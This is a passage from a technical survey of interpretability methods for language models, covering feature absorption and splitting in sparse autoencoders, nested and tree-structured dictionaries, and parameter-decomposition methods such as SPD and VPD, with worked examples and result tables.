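
With $p_{10} = 0.2$ and $p_{11} = 0.1$, it falls by a quarter:

| δ | Latent 1 when both are present | Latent 2 when both are present | Expected penalty, in units of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

At $\delta = 1$, the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. The child's decoder direction has grown to a length of 1.41, which most SAEs don't allow. If its length stays at 1, latent 2 needs an activity of 1.41, and the penalty still falls, but to 0.34 instead of 0.30. A TopK design has no penalty, but absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else.

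The calculation compares dictionaries within one family, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the best of all possible dictionaries absorbs. It also assumes fixed strengths and a child that never occurs without its parent. Chanin and colleagues relaxed these two assumptions in small trained SAEs with four latents for four features. When the parent's strength varied, its latent was usually weakly active instead of inactive. With the child present, the latent's activity was 0.22 when the parent had strength 1 and 0 when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activity on joint cases fell only to 0.67. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

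These small dictionaries had exactly as many latents as there were features, so absorption can occur without spare width, though it requires a latent for the child feature. A narrow dictionary for a language model has no latent for "short", so the general S latent has to respond to that word. Each specific latent that a wider dictionary adds can respond to some words in place of the general latent.

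### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by giving the model a few examples of words with their first letters and asking for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

At layer 3, in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although a probe for S recognised the first letter and the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general latent was on other S words, so it added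 about as much of the S direction.

Ablating the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent's effect reached 0.5. Ablating the "short" latent had no significant effect once the S direction was removed from it. So the model was using the first-letter information that this latent had absorbed.

The team then measured how often this happens. They took the tokens that a probe classified correctly and counted those on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, with averages up to about 0.35. They also found absorption in SAEs they had trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

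Chanin and colleagues consider their absorption rates underestimates, because the test ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. Shi and colleagues note that the thresholds were set by hand and that no one has estimated how many false positives they allow. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention heads have by then moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. Absorption may also be unusually likely in spelling, because a word always has the same first letter, so a latent for a particular word always implies the same letter feature. Many other hierarchies have exceptions.

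Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared widths across several SAE designs in SAEBench, a benchmark of eight tests. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction but worsened absorption in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, which is built to prevent it. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison fixed the number of training tokens and evaluated each dictionary once. The wide dictionaries may therefore have had too few examples for their rarer latents, which would make width look more harmful than it is.

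A wider dictionary can also help. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study of models that play board games, where the correct features are known from the state of the board. Wider dictionaries represented the board more accurately, but scores that did not use the known board states did not distinguish between the widths.

### Does width converge on the model's own units?

One hope was that a wide enough dictionary would contain all of the model's features, each with one latent. To test what a wider dictionary adds, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the same site in GPT-2 small. They added each latent of the 1,536-wide dictionary to the 768-wide one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error.

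| Latent in the wider dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike every latent in the narrow one (cosine similarity at most 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to a latent in the narrow one | 281 | 598 |

The wider dictionary's latents that were unlike any in the narrow one carried information the narrow one lacked. One of them, for example, represented the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the narrow dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Adding a latent similar to one already there usually made the narrow dictionary represent the same thing twice, but replacing the existing latent with the similar one could make the code sparser.

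The two groups overlap, since about a third of the similar latents also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask also call their threshold somewhat arbitrary. Still, the differences between widths are larger than chance differences between training runs. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which two dictionaries of 3,072 latents started from different random weights, and 94% of the latents in one had a match above 0.7 in the other. In the comparison of 1,536 with 768 latents, only 57% did.

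Some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled several latents in a narrower one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* investigates this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, space, and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

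The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. So wide dictionaries seem to contain combinations of features that narrower ones list separately, while narrow ones leave information out. The researchers conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible units, and they suggest trying several widths for each task.

That conclusion is better supported for completeness than for indivisibility. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. As Shi and colleagues note, it also worked on the decoder weights alone, without testing activations or interventions. The decomposition therefore shows that the directions share parts, but not that the model computes with those parts. A model may need to treat Einstein as a unit to recall facts that don't apply to other German scientists, even if the direction for Einstein overlaps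 with those for "Germany" and "science".

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studies a simpler case with a known answer, using data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The natural description has two latents, one pointing at the centre of each cloud. But a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best such pair for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. At that penalty, the two correct latents were active on fewer than 2% of the points. More training data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

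The extra latents lower the loss by fitting the random spread within each cloud, as with the dense noise described earlier. Two latents can account for at most two of the spread's 100 dimensions. The same paper reports a possible real case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the position of a name takes only two values, but at least ten latents represented it. They were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no visible pattern.

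A curved feature can also take up many latents. Bussmann and Leask found one latent for weekdays in their narrowest dictionary. Their dictionary with 49,152 latents had one for each day and others for several days at once. If the days are seven separate features, the wider dictionary matches the model more closely. But if the model stores the day as a position on a circle, these latents each cover part of a single curved feature.

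According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues studied such tiling in Llama 3.1 8B using five SAE designs. Each latent responded most strongly to a limited stretch of a curve. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers allowed more latents, far beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit. An accurate description of one such latent may not show the shape it belongs to.

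It isn't settled whether the circle or the tiles are the real unit. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of the activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. But a model that compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features, one per month, can produce a similar circle.

Even in theory, latents have no natural point at which to stop splitting as the dictionary widens. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) considers a point that two latents reconstruct together. If their directions are perpendicular and their activities are 3 and 4, the penalty is $7\lambda$. A single latent pointing directly at the point gives the same reconstruction with an activity of 5, so the penalty falls to $5\lambda$. With unlimited width, the optimum therefore gives a separate latent to every distinct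 direction in the data, except for points so close to the decoder bias that they need none. Real dictionaries are far narrower, but the loss pushes them towards this limit rather than towards the model's own number of features.

### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep general latents intact as the dictionary grows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced this version in 2025. It puts the latents in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, the reconstruction term becomes

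$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1, \ldots, M\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2.$$

The earlier parent and child example shows why this works. Suppose the smallest group contains only the parent latent, and the full dictionary contains both. The full reconstruction is still perfect for every $\delta$. But when both features are present, the small group reconstructs only $(1-\delta)f_1$. It unavoidably misses $f_2$, and absorption makes it also miss a fraction $\delta$ of $f_1$, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption now adds $p_{11}\delta^2$ to the loss and subtracts $\lambda p_{11}\delta$, so the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent latent keeps 95% of its activity.

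Compared with an ordinary dictionary, the nested design lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained about two percentage points less of the variance. This small loss is worth accepting for a dictionary whose general latents can serve as detectors.

This protection applies only when the parent first appears in a smaller group than the child, though. If both first appear in the same group, absorption still lowers the loss. The smallest group is also a narrow dictionary, which makes hedging more likely.

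Shi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance, so a Matryoshka SAE will arrange its latents from general to specific whether or not the model does. A lower absorption rate means that the general latents have fewer gaps relative to a human category such as "starts with S", but it doesn't show that the model organises its features into the same levels.

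Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if the first is active whenever the second is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can easily suggest hierarchies that aren't there. In one dictionary, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of a latent for political words such as "Republican", because it was weakly active on those words too. Another latent, which was active on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, passed as the parent of many others.

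Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's and the child's decoder directions to be similar to the direction of the child's concept, which they find by training a probe. Their Tree SAE assigns each child latent to a parent and lets it become active only when the parent is. During training, it moves inactive children to parents that need more children.

On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, reconstructed activations more accurately, and contained more parent-child pairs that met both requirements. That last comparison favours the Tree SAE, because its structure guarantees the first requirement for the pairs it assigns. It also had many more dead latents than the other designs, and some of its pairs still failed the second requirement. A third design, which picks latents one at a time and fits each to what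 the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, had the best reconstruction but worse absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE, so accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't ensure that general latents stay intact.

### Too few or too many active latents

The number of latents active at once, L0, can also distort a dictionary that has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that, for TopK SAEs that use the same directions to read and write and have no biases, the correct dictionary is not optimal if some inputs contain more than $k$ features, where $k$ is the number of latents allowed to be active.

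Take $k = 1$ and an input with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ at strength 1 and $f_2$ at strength 0.8. Only the latent for $f_1$ can be active. The table compares a pure latent with one that contains a little of $f_2$:

| Latent's direction | Squared error, $f_1$ alone | Squared error, both present |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0.64 |
| $0.98 f_1 + 0.20 f_2$ | 0.04 | 0.34 |

This much mixing lowers the average error if both features are present on at least 12% of the inputs where the latent is active. Mixing in a small share $\varepsilon$ of $f_2$ reduces the error by about $1.6\varepsilon$ when both are present and increases it by only $\varepsilon^2$ when $f_1$ is alone, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss however rarely the two occur together.

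The result resembles hedging, but here the dictionary already has a latent for $f_2$ and cannot use it, so adding latents for single features would not help. Extra width can help only by providing a latent for the combination, which is composition. The proof leaves out biases, which might offset some of the mixing between independent features. Shi and colleagues report that the mixtures found at low L0 combined correlated features, and that the study concluded L0 was too low in many commonly used dictionaries.

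A high L0 causes a different problem, because an SAE with enough active latents can use the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not those directions are meaningful. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. With about 256 or more active latents, and especially with 512, the dictionaries contained many latents that were active on a large share of tokens and seemed noticeably harder to interpret. At 512, widening the dictionary also reduced the error much less.

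In the first-letter experiments, the letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 were rarely wrong when active but missed many words. With a high L0, they detected more words but also activated on wrong ones. The best average F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the correct values, because the best L0 differed from letter to letter. They conclude that tuning width and L0 can reduce absorption but not remove it.

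### Is absorption the best solution, and does training find it?

The original proof left open whether the best possible dictionary shows absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a later proof, from Lionel Levine's research agenda MAIS, that it shows full absorption for two nested features. The optimal dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the combined direction of parent and child. This later proof assumes that each input gets the best possible sparse code, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its code in a single step.

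Dorrell reaches a related result without assuming how the data arose. For two latents, let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions. Consider only the inputs on which the first latent is off, and let $z$ be the activity of the second and $\mu$ its average over all inputs. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ has to lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{z - \mu}{\mu}.$$

Suppose the first latent detects dogs and the second detects labradors. When the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is always off too, so $z = 0$ and the only possible value is −1. Then $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning both latents point in the same direction. Two different latents in this relationship therefore can't both belong to an optimal dictionary. For independent, sparse features, $z$ can be zero or large when the first latent is off, so every angle is allowed.

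Absorption removes the conflict by turning the dog latent into one for "dogs other than labradors", while splitting does so by giving each breed its own latent. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the resulting latents represents "none of the other breeds" and still looks like the original dog latent.

Dorrell checked a trained SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations of this condition on the kind of text used in training. The check covered 14 million pairs among the 3,700 latents that were active often enough to measure. The result suggests that training comes close enough to an optimum to eliminate strict parent-child pairs, though violations did appear on French and German text and on computer code. The condition is also only necessary for an optimum, so meeting it doesn't show that the dictionary is optimal. And the check left out rare latents,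 which include many of the specific ones that could absorb a general feature.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which one parent latent replaces its children. Suppose $k$ children, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. Each direction is the sum of a shared parent direction and a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that belongs to that child alone. If the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, there are two simple options:

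- A latent for each child reconstructs the input exactly and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and loses the individual parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The parent latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1 for two active children and 0.625 for five. There is no threshold for a single child, because the child latent always gives a lower loss. So the formula doesn't explain why the S latent did not activate on "short", where only one child was present.

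If a Matryoshka SAE reserves a latent for the parent, the threshold for dropping the children's individual parts falls to $\alpha^2$. Nesting, which keeps general latents active, could therefore make a dictionary lose specific ones sooner.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence for the formula is mixed. A numerical check matched it in all 30 settings, but the check compared the same two costs as the formula. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The exceptions were the families with 16 children, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the individual parts. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the decoder directions of word families followed the predicted order, including for held-out families. But the researchers developed this measure after finding that family size dominated the one they had planned to use.

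Plascencia's own experiments are the clearest evidence that theory may not predict what trained dictionaries learn. They follow a design from the MAIS agenda, with 256 known features in 64 dimensions and a varying share of parent-child pairs. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with the exact procedure and another 3,300 with a faster one. None recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in the first 200 runs no setting matched more than 3.6% of the features on average. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, while nesting made little difference.

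This doesn't contradict the evidence for absorption in language models. Plascencia's dictionaries had roughly 75 to 120 latents active at once, counting even very weak activity, but only four to eight true features were present. With more active latents than the space has dimensions, the SAEs could reconstruct the data without finding its sparse structure, and few latents were close enough to a feature to absorb another. Nested features were also rarer in these data than independent ones, which makes the effect of nesting hard to isolate. Plascencia proposes repeating the experiment with equally frequent features, other SAE designs and exact sparse coding. These tests would help show whether the encoder, the data or the training procedure keeps these SAEs from the predicted optimum.

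## Does decomposing the weights remove the choice of layer and width?

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders all learn their dictionaries from activations, so a researcher has to choose where to collect the activations and how many latents to allow. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, and tries to make the network need only a few of them on any input. A piece can include weights from several layers and heads, so in principle the researcher doesn't have to choose a location in the network. The method's developers also argue that extra pieces should stay unused instead of splitting the useful ones.

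### From directions to weights

If $\theta$ is a list of all the network's weights, the method looks for components $P_c$ of the same length such that

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c.$$

The pentagon from the toy models of superposition is a simple example. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. When only one feature is present, removing the other four columns hardly changes the output. The natural components are therefore five matrices that each keep one column and set the rest to zero. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can't find these five components because it splits a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces.

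Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) to find such components. For each input, APD works as follows:

1. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. It adds up the $k$ components with the largest contributions and runs the network with only those weights.
3. It adjusts the components to bring this output closer to the original one. Two further penalties keep the sum of all components close to $\theta$ and discourage components that use more layers or directions than necessary.

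On the pentagon network, APD found five components that pointed almost exactly along the five columns but were about 10% too short.

A harder test spread each computation over two layers. It reused the task from the dispute over computing in superposition, with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, but put half the neurons in each of two MLPs. The network learned to use neurons in both MLPs for a single input. APD mostly recovered one component per input, with weights from both layers, though more components mixed two inputs than in a one-layer version.

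An APD component, unlike a crosscoder latent, consists of the weights that perform the computation. A researcher could therefore test whether layers perform a computation jointly by deleting the component's weights in the first layer.

APD is impractical for larger models, though. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so the 200 components in the two-layer test took 200 times the network's memory. The results also depended heavily on $k$, which the researcher has to guess.

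### Smaller pieces and random ablations

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $u_c v_c^\top$. Each subcomponent reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to one direction, $u_c$, much like a latent. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

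Instead of fixing $k$, SPD trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, a number between 0 and 1. It then rebuilds the matrix with random ablations:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The network has to give the same output either way. A penalty on $g_c$ encourages SPD to mark as few subcomponents as possible as important.

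To test whether SPD would use spare capacity, Bushnaq and colleagues added a step to the pentagon network that copies its two hidden dimensions. A transcoder could divide this step among more and more latents. SPD used five of its 20 subcomponents for the pentagon's directions and only two for the copying step.

SPD also handled the two-layer network and a three-layer version too difficult for APD. The two methods gave different results for the matrices that write the MLPs' results back to the residual stream. APD had split them into about 100 pieces, one for each input, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together and so formed a single large component. The SPD team attributes APD's result to a poor choice of $k$. But SPD also split the same kind of matrix into about 100 pieces when the team made its importance penalty too strong. They later found that most of this splitting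 disappeared once they stopped the strengths $m_c$ from falling below zero.

Using smaller subcomponents brings back part of the problem of layers, because each subcomponent belongs to one matrix. A mechanism that spans several layers therefore appears as separate subcomponents that someone has to group. In the toy networks, the researchers already knew the right groups.

### Why narrow pieces should fail

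The copying step shows how ablation in any combination could prevent splitting. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and most inputs need both. A dictionary could look sparser by having a separate piece for every common input. Suppose one piece copies anything along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another copies anything along $(0.8, 0.6)$. A remainder makes the pieces add up to the original matrix. For the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, only the first piece seems necessary:

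| Pieces left on | Output |
|---|---|
| First | (0.60, 0.80) |
| First and second | (1.37, 1.38) |
| First and remainder | (−0.17, 0.22) |
| All three | (0.60, 0.80) |

The output is correct if we remove both of the other pieces or neither of them, but wrong if we remove only one. SPD's random ablations include such cases, so they penalise this decomposition. Transcoder training has no similar check, because a latent that is inactive on an input adds nothing to the output, and the loss does not depend on what would happen if it were active.

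### Does the number of live pieces stop growing?

Random ablations can miss the rare combinations that do the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also uses gradients to search for the most harmful ablations and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. VPD penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens, because without this penalty a single subcomponent can combine two unrelated functions.

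The team applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices at once, so they did not have to choose a layer. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, about 10,000 had more than negligible average importance, and a typical token needed 205.

They then repeated the decomposition with half, two and four times as many subcomponents, so the four runs ranged from roughly 19,000 to 156,000. In every run, only about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were important at least once per million tokens. The figure of 10,000 is based on a different criterion. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same across runs. By contrast, in per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same model, nearly all latents were live at widths of about 4,000 and about 32,000, so the number of live latents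 grew with the dictionary.

This is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can have a natural size. A second test is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of pieces in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a large one, where a close match means a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the directions the pieces write. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's pieces often have no close match. When the team repeated VPD at the same width from different random starting points, the best match for a write direction had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. So we would expect few double matches for VPD even if some pieces had split.

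The same comparison shows that VPD doesn't always find the same pieces, even when the number of pieces is stable. Its developers suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

The researcher also still influences how finely VPD splits the weights. Results are sensitive to the strength of the importance penalty, and if the penalty on frequent use is too weak, VPD tends to find fewer subcomponents that each do several jobs. The width test held these settings fixed. VPD seems to have removed most of the effect of width, but the strengths of the penalties now have some of the effect that width had.

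### Pieces that span several heads

VPD treats the weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so a subcomponent can span several heads. In the model's second attention layer, which has six heads, no query or key subcomponent lay entirely in one head. This alone is weak evidence of shared computation, because nothing in VPD's training favors subcomponents that stay within one head.

Ablation gives stronger evidence. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were important on nearly every token, and together they raised attention to recent tokens. Their effect was strongest in the head that researchers would usually call the "previous token" head, but they also had this effect in most of the other heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. The heads seemed to read mostly different information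 from those tokens, which might let the layer copy more information than a single head could.

The attention scores split into one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents, as they did for pairs of SAE latents, but here both subcomponents come from the weights. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It combines with a key subcomponent for "it", mainly in two heads, to detect phrases like "it is". The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

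These cases show that several heads can share a function, but they don't confirm attention superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve that term for layers that spread computations over fewer heads than there are computations.

VPD's method for grouping subcomponents can't use the connection between the two halves of the "it is" detector. The method looks for subcomponents that are important on the same token, but the detector's query half acts at "is" and its key half at "it". The researchers found the pair by hand. They rarely used the automatic groups because single subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret.

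### Six subcomponents or 150?

Ablating subcomponents in any combination also exposes circuits that look complete but aren't. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction and found six. Four carry the female gender of "princess" to the next token, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

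But the six subcomponents are only part of the mechanism. When the researchers searched for harmful combinations of the other subcomponents to leave partly on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can promote "her", but they can't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. When the researchers required the circuit to withstand such combinations, it grew to 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. Many circuit studies ablate everything outside the circuit at once, and a high score on that test doesn't rule out the same problem.

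Even the larger circuit doesn't fully explain the computation. Its arrows come from gradients, which summarise one subcomponent's effect on another for a single prompt. VPD keeps the model's own MLP neurons, so one subcomponent's effect can still depend on the others, as in the earlier three-neuron example. Bushnaq and colleagues found early signs that VPD's subcomponents interact more simply than they could have, but haven't yet worked out general rules for these interactions.

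### How well does the guarantee hold?

The argument against splitting depends on the model tolerating every combination of "unimportant" ablations. To test whether it does, the team ran longer searches for harmful combinations and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
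| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Ablating subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant should not change the output. After 320 steps, however, the search had found ablations of these subcomponents alone that changed the output completely, so the decomposition is far from meeting this standard.

Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, however, because unused pieces still cause a little interference. Suppose 1,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some output at random. Their total is usually about 0.3 in either direction. A search that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, even if every piece is a real part of the model. To limit this, the team made the search use the same ablations for all 128 texts in a batch, but they have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough. The table therefore doesn't separate the damage caused by wrong pieces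 from the damage caused by interference.

VPD also loses some of the model's ability. With only the important subcomponents on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. When the team replaced only the MLPs, VPD was more accurate than ordinary transcoders with similar numbers of active units. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, could be more accurate than VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained for. Some raised the loss by about 0.2 when each took the original model's activations as input, but by about 3 when they took each other's output. VPD raised it by 0.3 to 0.4 in both cases.

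All of these tests come from VPD's developers, and most of them use one small model. The developers also found that the number of live pieces was stable in toy networks and in a smaller model trained on simple stories. Decomposing larger models will take a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

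### Sparse weights from the start

Another option is to train a model whose weights are mostly zero, so that each neuron has few connections to trace. A researcher may then be able to follow a computation across layers without first learning a dictionary or a decomposition. OpenAI published work on transformers trained this way in November 2025, and Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training among the methods that build interpretability into a model.

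Training a model with sparse weights restricts what it can learn. An ordinary network of the same shape could have the same weights as any sparse network, so the best sparse one can never fit the training data better than the best ordinary one, and it may need to be much larger to fit the data as well. Interpreting a weight-sparse model also explains only that model, so to learn how an existing model works, a researcher still has to decompose the existing model's weights or activations.

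## What can a study based on one layer's dictionary claim?

Most SAE studies still take a dictionary for one layer, find a latent with a clear description, and draw a conclusion about the model. But a latent can match a concept well, and editing it can even change the model's output, when it isn't a unit that the model computes with. Researchers can check their claim by repeating the test on a control that lacks the claimed property, such as a dictionary with random directions or a model with random weights. If the score hardly changes, the original score is not evidence for that property.

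### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Alongside the ordinary SAEs they trained three restricted kinds:

- *Frozen decoder.* The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The decoder directions can move, but their cosine similarity with their random starting values has to stay at 0.8 or above.
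- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The best restricted dictionary scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. As before, a language model used a latent's description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5.

The team also measured how well the single best latent for a concept detects it, and how well the latents support causal edits. For an edit, they took a word such as "Paris" and replaced some of its latent values with those of "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place the city in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there. These are the results for dictionaries with an L0 of 160:

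| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned the model's features. They say they are criticizing the tests, not rejecting SAEs. The conclusion is sound, but the editing result is weaker evidence for it than the scores of 0.73 and 0.72 suggest, because a soft-frozen direction isn't random. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can turn enough to reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature perpendicular to its starting value, which is about 30 times as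 high. When the team raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score was 0.68. Good scores therefore don't require directions that closely match features, but this control doesn't show that random directions are enough.

An edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact (about 0 in this case) and how often it leaves the other facts alone (about 1). Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder's gain was only about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's. At layer 19, and in Llama 3 8B, all the dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

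The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls had freely trained encoders, which would explain why their latents were readable. When the encoder directions were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So a readable latent is some evidence that the encoder has learned a pattern, but not that the decoder direction corresponds to a feature.

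### Editing only a few latents

An earlier experiment with frozen decoders gave a much clearer difference. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. The researchers tried to turn the activation from one prompt into the activation from another prompt with a different name or word order. They could remove latents active in the first prompt and add latents active in the second, up to a total of two, four or six changes. An algorithm picked the latents that brought the two activations closest together. An edit counted as successful if the model then made the same prediction as when the researchers swapped in the whole activation.

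For comparison, they built a dictionary from labels. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" was the average activation over prompts where that was true, minus the average over all prompts. Removing one such vector and adding another gave the right prediction more than 80% of the time, so a small edit can work if the dictionary has the right directions.

SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the position of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Those with frozen decoders did much worse, about as badly as SAEs trained on general web text. The web-text SAEs often needed changes to 32 or more latents to have a measurable effect. They were early SAEs without much tuning, but their poor performance is a reason for caution when using a general-purpose SAE to study a narrow task.

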